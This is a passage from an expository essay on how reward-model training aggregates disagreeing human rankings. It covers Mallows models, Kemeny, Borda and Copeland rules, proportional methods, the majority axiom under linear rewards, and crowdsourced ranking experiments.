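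A developer who has full rankings can detect that the fitted model is wrong. If it were right, the chance of ten rankings all being either abc or cba would be about 1 in 30,000. Even with only two or three raters per prompt, the developer can compare raters' rankings of the same answers and pool the results over many prompts. In a population like this one, two raters' rankings would be identical 52% of the time and exact reverses 48% of the time. The fitted model predicts 18% and 15%, with the remaining pairs falling between those extremes. Real raters also make errors, which would make the difference less clear, but more exact reversals than the model predicts would still be a warning.

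### What votes on pairs conceal

Votes on separate pairs show almost none of this. In the two-group population, votes on each of the three pairs split 60 to 40. The fitted Mallows model predicts 58% for a over b and for b over c, and 64% for a over c, so a developer would need many hundreds of votes on each pair to notice the difference.

Very different populations can even produce identical votes. For example, a second population could consist of five equal groups, each holding a different one of the six possible rankings, with nobody holding cba.

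| | Two groups | Five groups |
|---|---|---|
| Rankings | 60% abc, 40% cba | 20% each: abc, acb, bac, bca, cab |
| Prefer a to b | 60% | 60% |
| Prefer b to c | 60% | 60% |
| Prefer a to c | 60% | 60% |
| Pick a as best of three | 60% | 40% |
| Pick b as best of three | 0% | 40% |
| Pick c as best of three | 40% | 20% |

Kemeny's rule uses only the pairwise counts, so it returns abc for both populations. But b is nobody's favourite in one population and a joint favourite in the other. Asking people to pick the best of the three would reveal this difference, while no number of additional pairwise votes would.

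In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) assume that each answer has a value to each person and that these values follow a joint normal distribution across people, so people who like answer a may tend to dislike answer c. They prove that with three or more answers, infinitely many such distributions give the same votes on every pair. For example, if all answers have the same average value, every pair splits evenly whatever the correlations are. They also prove that people's choices of the best of three answers determine both the averages and the correlations, apart from a shift and a rescaling of the values that don't affect any choice.

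Correlations matter when two answers are nearly the same. Suppose people are evenly divided between a and c, and a′ is a paraphrase of a, so that all three pairs split 50–50. The Plackett–Luce model then predicts that two thirds of people will pick a or a′ as the best of the three, but only about half will, because the same people prefer both a and a′ to c. This is the red bus/blue bus problem, which Cherapanamjeri and colleagues trace to a 1960 work by the economist Gérard Debreu.

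*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) gives a short proof that developers cannot always recover the mix of preferences among users if each user judges only one pair. If half the users value an answer's features in one way and the other half in exactly the opposite way, every pair splits evenly, just as it would if nobody cared about the features. If each user instead picks the best of three answers, developers can recover the mix under mild conditions, provided scores are linear in the features. Halpern and colleagues describe a similar result for two comparisons per rater. A full ranking includes the rater's choice among every three answers, so developers who collect rankings have this information, but they lose it when they reduce the rankings to counts on pairs.

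### Asking the same rater twice

A developer who has only pairwise comparisons can learn more by repeating some of them. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) show in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous votes on a pair can't distinguish between raters who waver, raters who firmly disagree with one another, and raters who see no difference but have to choose. All three populations below vote 60 to 40 for a over b.

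| Population | Two different raters disagree | One rater, asked twice, disagrees | Rater reports no preference, if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks a 60% of the time | 48% | 48% | 0% |
| 60% always pick a, 40% always pick b | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% always pick a, 80% see no difference and guess | 48% | 40% | 80% |

The first gap, between disagreement with others and disagreement with oneself, measures how much of the disagreement lasts. Let m be a rater's average vote on the pair if asked many times, counting +1 for a and −1 for b. Saravanan and colleagues prove that

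$$D_{\text{different raters}} - D_{\text{same rater}} = \frac{\tau}{2}, \qquad \tau = \operatorname{Var}(m),$$

where D is the chance of disagreement and the variance is taken over raters. The standard argument for Kemeny's rule implies that τ is zero, because raters with the same true ranking and the same φ should disagree with themselves as often as with each other. Since the formula is linear in τ, the developer can average both rates over a whole dataset and doesn't need many raters on any one prompt.

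Both rates have to come from the same people and prompts. It would be meaningless, for example, to compare how often the participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* changed their own answers with how often OpenAI's contractors disagreed with each other. Raters also have to judge afresh the second time, but they may remember what they chose.

A large τ doesn't prove that values differ. A rater who believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia will give the same wrong answer next week. Saravanan and colleagues don't equate lasting disagreement with a difference in values. With their method, a developer can learn how much disagreement would remain after more votes from the same person. To find out whether the remaining disagreement is error, the developer still needs known answers or some other outside check.

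### Fitting several true rankings

If raters fall into groups, one remedy is to give each group its own true ranking. A mixture of Mallows models supposes that a rater belongs to group j with probability w_j and then reports a ranking with noise around that group's ranking σ_j:

$$P(\tau) = \sum_{j=1}^{g} w_j\, \frac{\varphi_j^{\,d(\sigma_j,\tau)}}{Z_k(\varphi_j)}.$$

A mixture with two groups fits the eulogy rankings perfectly, with weight 60% on abc, weight 40% on cba, and φ = 0 in both groups. If the split were 51 to 49, only the weights would change.

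The developer can recover the groups only from data that show which judgements came from the same rater. *Learning Mixtures of Permutations* (Mao and Wu, 2020) explains that if two groups disagree about a and b, a rater's vote on that pair shows which group the rater is in. The same rater's vote on any other pair then shows what that group thinks about it. In the two-group population, everyone who prefers a to b also prefers b to c, while in the five-group population only a third of those who prefer a to b do. Without noise, identifying g groups takes sets of ⌊log₂ g⌋ + 1 comparisons from the same rater, which is two for two or three groups and three for four to seven.

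The noisier the raters, the more rankings this takes. Mao and Wu show that when raters are close to guessing and the g groups are of equal size, the number of rankings needed grows as 1/(1−φ) to the power 2⌊log₂ g⌋ + 2. Halving 1−φ therefore multiplies that number by 4 with one group, by 16 with two or three, and by 64 with four to seven.

Full rankings identify the mixture if all groups have the same known φ. Liu and Moitra (2018), in *Efficiently Learning Mixtures of Mallows Models*, trace this result to a calculation by Zagier in mathematical physics. They extend it to groups with different, unknown φ and give an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of answers. The groups must differ enough from one another and from random guessing, and the proof requires at least 10g² answers for g groups, which is 90 for three groups. A rater usually sees fewer than ten, so the proof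 does not cover typical preference data, though that many answers may not be necessary.

A bigger practical problem is that the theory assumes many rankings of the same answers. With three raters per prompt, drawn from a population split 60–40 between two groups, all three come from the same group on 28% of prompts. The developer has to track each rater's choices across prompts instead. Chidambaram and colleagues do this by alternating between two steps. They use all of a rater's choices to estimate the probability that the rater belongs to each group, then train a separate language model for each group, weighting raters by those probabilities.

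The developer must then decide which of several models to give a new user. When the user's group is unknown, Chidambaram and colleagues combine the models to minimise the largest regret, where a group's regret is how much worse off it is than it would be with its own model. Suppose each eulogy is worth 2 to a user who ranks it first, 1 if second and 0 if last, and ignore the usual penalty for departing from the original model. Always giving b then gives each group a regret of 1, as does choosing a or c with equal probability, and no other combination makes the largest regret smaller. The method ignores group sizes, so the result would be the same if 99% of raters had reported abc.

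A second group in a fitted mixture need not have different values, either. *Concentric mixtures of Mallows models for top-k rankings* (2020) studies groups that share a true ranking and differ only in accuracy. One test starts with 98 students' rankings of five words by how strongly they associated each with "idea", and adds up to 196 simulated raters who ranked at random. The mixture fitted the combined data better than a single Mallows model did, though the second group was pure noise. If the groups' rankings differ, as they do for the eulogies, the smaller group may have other values or may share a mistake, and the mixture fits equally well in both cases.

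### A range of scores for each answer

Siththaranjan and colleagues keep one reward model but have it predict a distribution of scores for each answer. One version predicts the mean and variance of a normal distribution, and the other predicts probabilities for a fixed set of scores. Training maximizes the probability of the observed choices, assuming that each answer's score is drawn independently from its distribution and the answer with the higher score is chosen.

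The second version can reproduce the 60–40 votes exactly. Suppose b always scores 0, a scores 1 with probability 60% and −1 otherwise, and c scores 1 with probability 40% and −1 otherwise. Then a beats b 60% of the time, and b beats c 60% of the time. If ties count as half a win, a also beats c 60% of the time (0.36 + 0.24). The average scores of a, b and c are 0.2, 0 and −0.2, which gives the order abc. A developer who prefers to avoid answers that some people dislike can instead compare low quantiles of the score distributions, which puts b first.

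That cautious choice can change, because other score distributions fit the same votes. Suppose a always scores 0, b scores slightly above 0 with probability 40% and slightly below otherwise, and c scores far above both with probability 40% and far below both otherwise. Every pair still splits 60 to 40, but the cautious choice is now a. Drawing scores independently also leaves out the main fact about this population, that the people who like a are the ones who dislike c.

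Siththaranjan and colleagues found that caution helped with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a harmful answer out of a chatbot. A standard reward model trained on the mixed helpfulness and harmlessness data rated the harmful answer higher on 25% of such prompts. The version with fixed scores did so on 32% when the researchers compared averages and on 13% when they compared the lowest 1% of each distribution. Its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66% either way, against 68% for the standard model. Caution is easy to defend here because the harmlessness standard was meant to rule out harmful answers.

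For eulogies, choosing b may please hardly anyone. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equal groups of users. The first group values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. The second values the long summary at 0, the medium one at 1 and the short one at 4. The third values the medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. The medium summary has the lowest average value, 1 compared with 1.33 for each of the others, but two of the three groups prefer it to the long summary and two of the three prefer it to the short one. Kemeny's rule and Borda's rule both rank it first.

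### Giving the minority a share

Proportional methods aim to give a group that makes up 40% of raters about 40% of the influence. Kemeny himself proposed one such rule in 1959, alongside the rule that now bears his name. Lederer, Peters and Wąs (2024), in *The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings*, revive it. It minimises the sum of the squared distances,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} d(\sigma,\tau_i)^2,$$

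so one large disagreement counts for more than several small ones. Kemeny's rule behaves like a median and the squared rule like a mean.

When raters report only two different rankings, the squared rule divides the contested pairs between them in proportion to their support, as closely as whole numbers allow. The eulogy groups disagree on three pairs, and 60% of three is 1.8, so the result agrees with abc on two pairs and with cba on one. Both acb and bac do this, each with an average squared distance of 2.2, compared with 3.6 for abc. The same two rankings tie for first when the split is 51 to 49. The squared rule returns abc only once support for abc reaches five sixths, or about 83%.

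The minority therefore wins one pair in three. The drawbacks are that nobody reported the merged ranking, a tie-break decides which pair the minority wins, and the rule violates the majority axiom. Lederer and colleagues recommend the squared rule for cases such as combining a ranking of hotels by price with one by review score, but they accept that Kemeny's majoritarian behaviour is desirable when the aim is to find a true ranking. If the 40% had misread the instructions, the squared rule would put one of their mistakes into the training data.

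The squared rule also needs whole rankings. It returns abc for the five-group population, although the votes on every pair are the same as for the two groups. With only two answers, the distance is either 0 or 1, so squaring changes nothing. A developer who applies the squared rule to single comparisons is therefore taking a majority vote, with no proportionality.

Another way to share influence is to vary the answer that users see. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, work from votes on pairs and aim to produce each answer about as often as people rank it first. Pairs don't reveal how many people rank an answer first, but they set an upper limit. At most 40% of raters can have b as their favourite, since only 40% prefer b to a. The limit for answer i is its worst result against any other answer, and the method chooses answers in proportion to these limits:

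$$u_i = \min_{j \neq i} P(i \text{ preferred to } j), \qquad \pi_i = \frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}.$$

The limits for the eulogies are 0.6 for a, 0.4 for b and 0.4 for c, so users would see a 43% of the time and b and c 29% each. The ornate eulogy gets most of its share, but b gets as much although it is nobody's favourite, because the votes on pairs are also consistent with the five-group population. With a 51 to 49 split, the shares are 34%, 33% and 33%. With only two answers, the method is exactly proportional and returns 60% and 40%. Kim and colleagues prove that with M answers, no method based on pairs can guarantee every group more than 2/M of its proportional share, which is half when there are four answers.

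Proportionality lowers average approval. In a test using 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, people preferred the proportional method's choice to a random film 60% of the time, compared with 78% for standard RLHF. Kim and colleagues add a parameter that gradually shifts the method towards the majority's choice, but no setting can satisfy both aims, because a rule that always returns an answer that beats every other by majority gives no share of its choices to people who prefer another answer.

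Varying the answer makes sense for eulogies, where some users will want the ornate one, but it makes no sense for questions of fact. If 40% of raters believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the proportional method will give that wrong answer 40% of the time.

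## The majority axiom and whether a reward model can satisfy it

When raters disagree over values, a developer can still defend Kemeny's rule as a fair way of counting their votes, because it satisfies the majority axiom. This axiom, which social choice theorists call pairwise majority consistency, requires a rule to return a ranking if it agrees with a strict majority of raters on every pair of answers. But the developer trains the language model on a reward model's scores, and those scores can put the answers in a different order.

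### Why Kemeny's rule follows consistent majorities

The total distance D(σ) is a sum over pairs of answers. For each pair, it counts the raters who disagree with the order in σ, so following the majority adds less to the total than going against it. If one ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, it has a smaller total than any other ranking, because every other ranking goes against the majority on at least one pair.

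If the majorities form a cycle, no ranking agrees with all of them, and the axiom doesn't constrain the ranking. Kemeny's rule then chooses the ranking that overrules majorities with the smallest total margin. In Young's example with thirteen voters, it keeps b over c (a margin of 9) and a over b (3), and overrules c over a (1).

Majorities still constrain a Kemeny ranking when there is a cycle. An answer that beats every other by majority comes first, because moving it to the top from any lower position would reduce the total number of disagreements. Each answer also beats or ties the one directly below it, since otherwise swapping the two would reduce that total without affecting any other pair.

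Cycles are rare when few raters rank few answers. With three raters and three answers, the Mallows model produces a cycle 0.3% of the time at p = 0.84 and 4.5% of the time at p = 0.6. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that the chance of a cycle approaches 1 as the number of answers grows, even with three raters.

A developer can also leave a cycle unranked. Halpern and colleagues describe maximal lotteries, which choose an answer at random, with probabilities set so that no other way of choosing would beat the lottery on average in the raters' pairwise votes. For the thirteen voters, the lottery picks answer a 69% of the time, c 23% and b 8%. It picks c more often than b, even though b beats c by 11 to 2, because c is the only answer that beats a.

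### Conditions that single out Kemeny's rule

Ranked pairs and Copeland's rule also satisfy the majority axiom, so choosing Kemeny's rule over them requires further conditions. Young and Levenglick (1978), in *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle*, proved that only Kemeny's rule meets all of the following conditions.

1. The rule treats all voters alike and all alternatives alike.
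2. If two groups of voters separately produce the same ranking, the rule returns that ranking for both groups together. If the groups produce several tied rankings, the combined result consists of the ones they share. Ge and colleagues call this condition separability.
3. If one alternative stands directly above another in the result, no majority prefers the lower one. If the two are tied, swapping them gives an equally good result.

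Separability matters to a developer who hires raters in batches, because it would be odd if both batches supported the same ranking and the pooled data supported another. Ranked pairs respects majorities between neighbours in the ranking but fails separability, the property Conitzer and Sandholm used to test for a noise model. Borda's rule satisfies separability because its scores add up across batches, but it can place b directly above a when most raters prefer a.

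Copeland's rule also fails separability. In an example from Ge and colleagues, the rule gives a group of five voters and a group of three the same ranking of seven alternatives, with a first and b second. Among all eight voters, b beats each of the six other alternatives by 5 to 3, while a beats only five alternatives, so the rule ranks b first.

Young's 1988 paper replaced the condition on neighbours with unanimity and local independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the rule to order two neighbours as it would if they were the only alternatives. For two answers, the remaining conditions already force a majority vote. Suppose five raters prefer a and three prefer b. Three raters from each side form a tied group, since the rule treats all raters equally and all answers equally. The other two raters both prefer a, so combining the groups under separability gives a over b.

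### The same votes from different causes

The majority axiom depends only on how many raters prefer each answer in a pair, so it applies the same way regardless of why they voted as they did. If three of five raters prefer b to a, the axiom requires b to come first in every row of the table. The probabilities assume that either answer was equally likely to be better before anyone voted.

| Why the raters voted this way | What their votes imply |
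|---|---|
| All five err independently and are right 70% of the time | b is better, with probability 70% |
| One who prefers a is an expert, right 90% of the time, and the other four are right 60% of the time | a is better, with probability 80% |
| b is longer, and raters pick the longer answer 80% of the time when it is better and 60% when it is worse | a is better, with probability 63% |
| The raters like different styles and none is mistaken | 60% of them like b better |

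When raters are independent and equally skilled, the majority axiom and the Mallows likelihood support the same answer. When their skill differs, the axiom rules out giving an expert's vote enough weight to override the majority. When raters share a bias, the merged ranking reproduces it, and adding more raters would not help. A developer therefore can't cite the axiom as evidence that the merged ranking is correct.

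If raters differ only in taste, the axiom is a principle of fairness, but Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, doubt that it is always desirable. With two groups of voters, the axiom requires the result to switch completely from one group's ranking to the other's when the first group's share falls from just above half to just below. They suggest that a compromise between the two rankings would be better in many applications.

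### What Bradley–Terry training does with raw votes

Training on all the raters' votes without merging them applies a voting rule, even though the developer has not chosen one. If every rater judges every pair and each answer can have any score, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks the answers in the same order as Borda's rule. Halpern and colleagues trace the key equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who published it decades before Bradley and Terry.

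Let V(y) be the number of pairwise votes for answer y, and n the number of raters. At the lowest loss, a small change to any one score makes no difference, so the derivative with respect to r(y) is zero. This gives

$$\frac{V(y)}{n} = \sum_{z \neq y} \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big).$$

In other words, the number of votes the model predicts for each answer equals the number it received. Adding σ(0) = ½ to both sides extends the sum to all answers, including y itself:

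$$\frac{V(y)}{n} + \frac{1}{2} = f\big(r(y)\big), \qquad f(t) = \sum_{z} \sigma\big(t - r(z)\big).$$

The function f is the same for every answer and always increases with t, so an answer with more votes must have a higher score. The proof assumes that the best scores are finite.

In the five-rater example, b has seven pairwise votes, a has six and c has two. If c's score is fixed at 0, the best fit gives a about 1.24 and b about 1.55. The model therefore predicts that 58% of raters prefer b to a, although 60% prefer a to b. All five raters prefer b to c, while only three prefer a to c. Because the model scores all three responses on a single scale, this difference raises b's score above a's despite a's 3–2 majority over b.

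The next stage of training can magnify such a reversal. Halpern and colleagues' idealised solution multiplies the language model's original probability of producing an answer by e^{βr}, where r is the answer's score and β sets how strongly training favours high scores. With β = 10, b's lead of 0.3 multiplies the odds of producing b rather than a by about 20.

The Borda order also depends on which other answers the developer sampled. Suppose the language model also produced three paraphrases of b, and a tie counts as half a vote for each answer. Answer a gains three votes against each paraphrase and b gains two and a half, so a now leads by 15 to 14.5 even though no rater's opinion has changed. Kemeny's rule puts a above b with or without the paraphrases, because a majority of raters prefers a to b and to each paraphrase.

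Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, who give less weight to answers that have many near-duplicates. The developer has to choose how to measure the similarity between answers, and the weights depend on that choice.

### Majority labels and Copeland's rule

Many developers reduce the votes on each pair to one majority label before training. Xiao and colleagues prove that the fitted model then ranks answers by Copeland's rule, which orders them by how many others they beat. The derivation is the same as for Borda's rule, except that each answer's total is its number of majority wins.

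If the majorities are consistent, no finite scores minimize the loss, but spreading the scores further apart in the majority order brings it arbitrarily close to zero. Any scores that reverse a majority have a loss of at least log 2 (about 0.69) on that pair, so scores with a low enough loss must follow the majority order, and the majority axiom holds.

Training on majority labels can differ from Kemeny's rule when the majorities form a cycle. In Young's example, each of the three answers beats one other, so this training gives them all the same score. The labels record votes of 11 to 2 and 7 to 6 in the same way, so they lose the evidence that b is much better than c.

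| Training data | Order for the five raters | Order for Young's thirteen voters |
|---|---|---|
| Every raw vote | bac | bac |
| One majority label per pair | abc | all three tied |
| Pairs taken from the Kemeny ranking | abc | abc |

If each pair has only one rater, the raw votes and majority labels are the same. Xiao and colleagues prove that ordinary training then satisfies the majority axiom, and they use this to explain why RLHF works well in practice. The result gives that explanation limited support, because each majority label reflects only one rater's vote.

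If a member of the five-rater group is drawn at random to label each pair, the labels match the group's majority order abc only 36% of the time, and they form a cycle 24% of the time. A reward model that fits the labels well may therefore not reflect the group's preferences. If one rater ranks all three answers, as InstructGPT's contractors did, the fitted model reproduces that rater's ranking, which is abc 60% of the time.

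### When the reward model cannot give every order

A real reward model computes all scores with the same parameters, which lets it score answers that no rater has seen but also means that the scores can't be set separately. Ge and colleagues study the simplest case, in which a fixed list of features describes each answer and the score is a weighted sum of those features. This corresponds to training only the last layer of a reward model.

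Such a linear reward may be unable to produce the order the raters want. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives an example with one feature, whose value is 0 for a, 1 for b and 2 for c. A positive weight gives the order cba and a negative weight gives abc, so the other four orders are impossible.

A linear reward with d features can rank up to d + 1 answers in any order, provided their feature vectors are affinely independent. A model with thousands of features can therefore produce any ranking of nine answers to one prompt, but it must use the same weights for every prompt. Each set of nine answers adds eight independent feature differences, so with 4,096 features the guarantee covers at most 512 prompts, while InstructGPT's reward-model dataset had about 33,000.

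Training may not find the right order even when a linear reward could produce it. Ge and colleagues prove that fitting a linear reward to raw votes can violate both the majority axiom and Pareto optimality, which requires the model to follow a unanimous preference. The theorem covers the Bradley–Terry loss and every other convex loss that can fall below its value at a tie and is either strictly convex or never decreases as the wrong answer's lead grows.

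A small variant of their construction uses the two groups who disagreed about eulogies. It adds an answer c′, a light revision of c that everyone considers slightly better. The majority group weights the two features by 1 and 3, and the minority group weights them by −1 and 0.

| Answer | Features | Score for the 60% group | Score for the 40% group | Fitted Bradley–Terry score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
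| a | (2, 1) | 5 | −2 | 0.49 |
| b | (1, 1) | 4 | −1 | 0.33 |
| c′ | (−0.02, 0.01) | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.002 |
| c | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every rater prefers c′ to c, yet the fitted model scores c higher. The model can score c′ higher, since it does so with the majority group's own weights. c′ scores above c only if the second weight is more than twice the first. The fit makes the two weights nearly equal because that better matches the 60–40 votes on the other five pairs. The features of c and c′ are so similar that correcting their order would hardly reduce the loss. If each answer had its own score, the fit could raise c′ without changing the other answers' scores.

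Multiplying both weights by a large number would not help either, because it would exaggerate the score differences on the pairs where the groups disagree. Disputed pairs keep the scores close together, and fitting the model assigns the available differences to the comparisons that affect the loss most. Hollender and Kraiczy compare this to allocating a limited budget.

Such failures can still occur with a more flexible reward model. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that both axioms can fail for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree. Pareto optimality can also fail for neural networks with one hidden layer, whatever their width, if the parameters have a suitable limit. They conjecture that the same is true of deeper networks and transformers. The proofs construct a set of answers for each model size on which the model fails, so they don't show how often a large reward model would reverse a unanimous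 preference in practice.

### Choosing among the orders that are possible

Training a linear reward model on majority labels restores the majority axiom whenever some weights produce the majority order, but it does not restore Pareto optimality. Ge and colleagues prove that no rule for linear rewards can guarantee Pareto optimality if its only input is which answer in each pair the majority prefers.

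The proof uses an answer that beats every other by majority but that no linear reward can rank first, so the rule must rank some other answer above it. The rule uses only the direction of each majority. Whichever answer it ranks above the majority winner, there is a set of votes with the same majority directions in which every voter prefers the majority winner to that answer.

Kemeny's rule uses the size of each majority as well as its direction. Linear Kemeny restricts the choice to rankings that a linear reward can produce and returns the one with the fewest pairwise disagreements with the raters. It satisfies the majority axiom because a consistent majority ranking has the fewest disagreements whenever a linear reward can produce it. It also satisfies separability, because the total number of disagreements is the sum of the disagreements within each group of raters. But Ge and colleagues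 show that it violates Pareto optimality.

The example has 20 answers, divided into one pair and six triples. Given the answers' features, any linear reward must reverse the standard order of at least one of these seven sets. Six voters each reverse a different triple, and all six put answer 1 above answer 2.

Reversing a triple contradicts five voters on three pairs, for 15 disagreements. Each of the other five triples has one dissenting voter, which adds 15 more, for a total of 30. Reversing the pair contradicts all six voters once each, for 6 disagreements, and the six triples add 18, for a total of 24. Linear Kemeny therefore puts answer 2 above answer 1, against a unanimous vote, because this gives the fewest disagreements of any possible order. Answer 1 is also every voter's favourite, so the rule violates majority consistency, which requires an answer that most voters rank first to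 come first.

A developer could forbid orders that reverse a unanimous preference, but the rule would then violate separability. In the example, the six voters' own rankings would tie at 30 disagreements, and a tie-break might select the first voter's. A second group has two voters who share the first voter's ranking and one who reverses only the pair. On its own, this group also produces the first voter's ranking. When the groups are combined, the preference for answer 1 over answer 2 is no longer unanimous, so the prohibition no longer applies. The order that reverses the pair then wins, with 32 disagreements against 34.

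Ge and colleagues propose a different rule, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. It gives first place to the answer with the most majority wins among those that a linear reward can put first without reversing a unanimous preference. It fills each later place in the same way.

| Rule | Majority axiom | Pareto optimality | Separability | Majority consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kemeny, all orders possible | yes | yes | yes | yes |
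| Linear Kemeny | yes | no | yes | no |
| Linear Kemeny, unanimous preferences enforced | yes | yes | no | no |
| Leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality | yes | yes | no | yes |

Leximax Copeland runs in polynomial time, whereas the known method for linear Kemeny checks orders one by one. But Leximax Copeland assumes that a linear reward could reproduce each voter's own ranking. Nasipuri and colleagues point out that a developer can't test this without collecting complete rankings, and that the rule may return nothing if the assumption is false.

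### Measuring how far the features fall short

Nasipuri and colleagues give an exact test of whether a linear reward can satisfy a set of required preferences. For each preference, the test subtracts the features of the worse answer from those of the better one. A linear reward can satisfy every preference unless some combination of these differences, with no negative multipliers and at least one positive one, adds up to zero.

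Suppose a, b and c have features of 0, 1 and 2, and the required order is bca. Ranking b above c requires a negative weight, because b's feature minus c's is −1. Ranking c above a requires a positive weight, because c's feature minus a's is +2, so no weight can satisfy both.

When the test fails, the method adds a separate correction to each answer's score and finds the smallest total correction that satisfies the axioms. If the majority preferences form a cycle, the method first drops enough of them to break the cycle but keeps every unanimous preference. A solution always exists, and the size of the corrections shows how far the features are from representing the raters' majority preferences.

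The corrections don't help with new answers, which have none, so a second version of the method also penalises the mistakes that the linear part makes on its own. Nasipuri and colleagues tested it on data from the Habermas Machine, a system for group deliberation. For each question, five people had ranked four AI-written statements. Nasipuri and colleagues sampled 500 questions and described each statement by 768 features.

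| Preferences that the linear reward reversed | Ordinary Bradley–Terry fit | Method with penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 2.24% | 0.44% |
| Other majorities | 22.71% | 1.72% |
| All | 17.51% | 1.39% |

The size of the gap suggests that the loss caused many of the reversals, since far fewer were possible with the same features. But the test counted reversals on the same comparisons the method had used for fitting, so it doesn't show that the new reward would predict majorities better on other questions.

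### Changing the comparisons instead of the loss

A developer who wants to keep the usual loss can change the data instead. For a linear reward, only the difference between two answers' features matters, and long or common differences have the most influence. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that ordinary training satisfies Pareto optimality if the differences all have the same length and point equally often in every direction, and at least two voters weight the features differently.

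Under those conditions, how well the reward fits a voter depends only on the angle between the reward's weights and the voter's. If the reward reverses a preference that all voters share, turning its weights towards that preference brings them closer to every voter's weights, so the original weights can't have been the best fit.

The majority axiom can still fail. In the eulogy example, rescaling every difference to length 1 before training puts c′ above c, as every rater prefers. But it also raises b's score from 0.33 to about 1.2 and a's from 0.49 to about 0.6, so the model ranks b above a even though 60% of the raters prefer a. Rescaling is easy, but covering all directions evenly would require reweighting comparisons or collecting new ones.

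Hollender and Kraiczy apply this result mainly to training on written principles, with helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness as the voters. Unanimity is common among three principles, and reversing a unanimous preference would be hard to excuse. Unanimity is rarer among many human raters, so the majority axiom is the one that usually applies, and Hollender and Kraiczy's method doesn't guarantee it.

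### Richer features and cycles

Richer features let a reward model distinguish more answers, but they can't remove a preference cycle. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) divides the model's avoidable loss into two parts. The embedding loss comes from treating different answers as identical, and the agreement cost comes from preferences that no single scale of scores can reproduce. Richer features reduce the embedding loss but can increase the agreement cost, because they expose cycles among answers the model previously couldn't distinguish.

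In one of their examples, two thirds of raters prefer a to b, two thirds prefer b to c, and two thirds prefer c to a. If the features don't distinguish a from c, those two must have equal scores, and the model's best prediction is an even split on every pair. If the features distinguish all three, equal scores still fit best because of the cycle. In both cases the loss is about 0.057 above the minimum on each pair. This excess is all embedding loss in the first case and all agreement cost in the second.

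Dong and colleagues conclude that the largest set of features can be worse than a smaller one. In their experiments, the total loss was often lowest at an intermediate size. This could not happen with unlimited data and perfect fitting, because a reward model could ignore the extra features and do as well as before. The intermediate optimum must therefore come from limited data, imperfect training or restrictions on the scores.

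## Experiments in which the correct ranking is known

To measure how often Kemeny's rule finds the true ranking, researchers need to know that ranking from another source. No such source exists for the correct order of three eulogies, so researchers have tested voting rules on puzzles, general-knowledge questions and simulated votes. Experiments with people test the rules on real errors, but the results may not carry over to judgements of helpfulness because the questions have right answers. In a simulation, researchers choose how raters err and can break an assumption on purpose, but they can't learn how people actually err.

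### Ranking puzzles and dots

Mao, Procaccia and Chen (2013), in *Better Human Computation Through Principled Voting*, paid workers on the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk to rank sets of four items. In one task, workers ordered sliding puzzles with eight numbered tiles by the number of moves needed to solve them, from fewest to most. In the other, they ordered pictures from fewest dots to most. The researchers knew the correct order in both tasks because they had generated the pictures and used a search program to find the shortest solution to each puzzle.

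Each task had four levels of difficulty. The dot pictures in a set had 200, 209, 218 and 227 dots at the easiest level, and 200, 203, 206 and 209 at the hardest. The puzzles' distances from the solution always rose in steps of three moves, starting at 5 moves at the easiest level and 11 at the hardest. Each level had 40 sets, and about 20 workers ranked each set, which gave 3,200 rankings for each task, from about 1,300 people in all.

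The researchers repeatedly drew ten workers' rankings of a set, combined them using five methods and compared the results with the correct order. Three of the methods were Kemeny's rule, Borda's rule and plurality. The fourth, maximin, orders items by their worst result against any other item. The fifth, a Thurstone model, resembles Bradley–Terry but assumes normally distributed errors.

Kemeny's rule, Borda's rule and the Thurstone model reversed similar numbers of pairs, and none of the three was clearly best. Plurality and maximin reversed noticeably more. All five methods reversed an average of roughly 0.6 to 1.8 of the six pairs, depending mainly on difficulty. When only the top item mattered, Borda's rule was consistently among the worst methods, while plurality was never the worst.

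The usual noise models predict different results from those the workers produced. Mao and colleagues also simulated 100,000 groups of ten voters ranking four items at each noise level. Under Condorcet's model, plurality was the worst at finding the top item, and Borda's rule reversed the fewest pairs until p passed 0.6, after which Kemeny's rule was slightly better. The mismatch with the workers' results is indirect evidence against the Mallows model, because the researchers did not fit the model to the workers' rankings. Unequal skill could explain the mismatch for the puzzles, since most workers compared them in their heads while a few wrote programs to solve them. It explains the mismatch for the dots less convincingly, because workers' comments gave no sign of different strategies.

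Procaccia and colleagues later used the same data to compare eleven common rules, including Kemeny's, with their own rule for worst-case errors. Their rule takes as input t, the raters' average distance from the correct order. Given the actual t, it came closer to the correct order than any of the eleven in both tasks. It still did better than all of them when t was moderately overstated, but not always when t was understated.

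Their rule can improve on Kemeny's by choosing a compromise. If Young's thirteen voters disagree with the true ranking on an average of at most 1.5 pairs, the true ranking could be abc, bca or bac. The rule returns bac, which differs from each of the other two on one pair, whereas the Kemeny ranking, abc, differs from bca on two.

The new rule had an advantage in this comparison because the researchers calculated t from the correct ranking. A developer who doesn't know the correct ranking might instead use the raters' average distance from the Kemeny ranking, but that is never larger than t. With this estimate, the rule returns the Kemeny ranking unless several rankings tie.

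### How people's errors differ from the Mallows model

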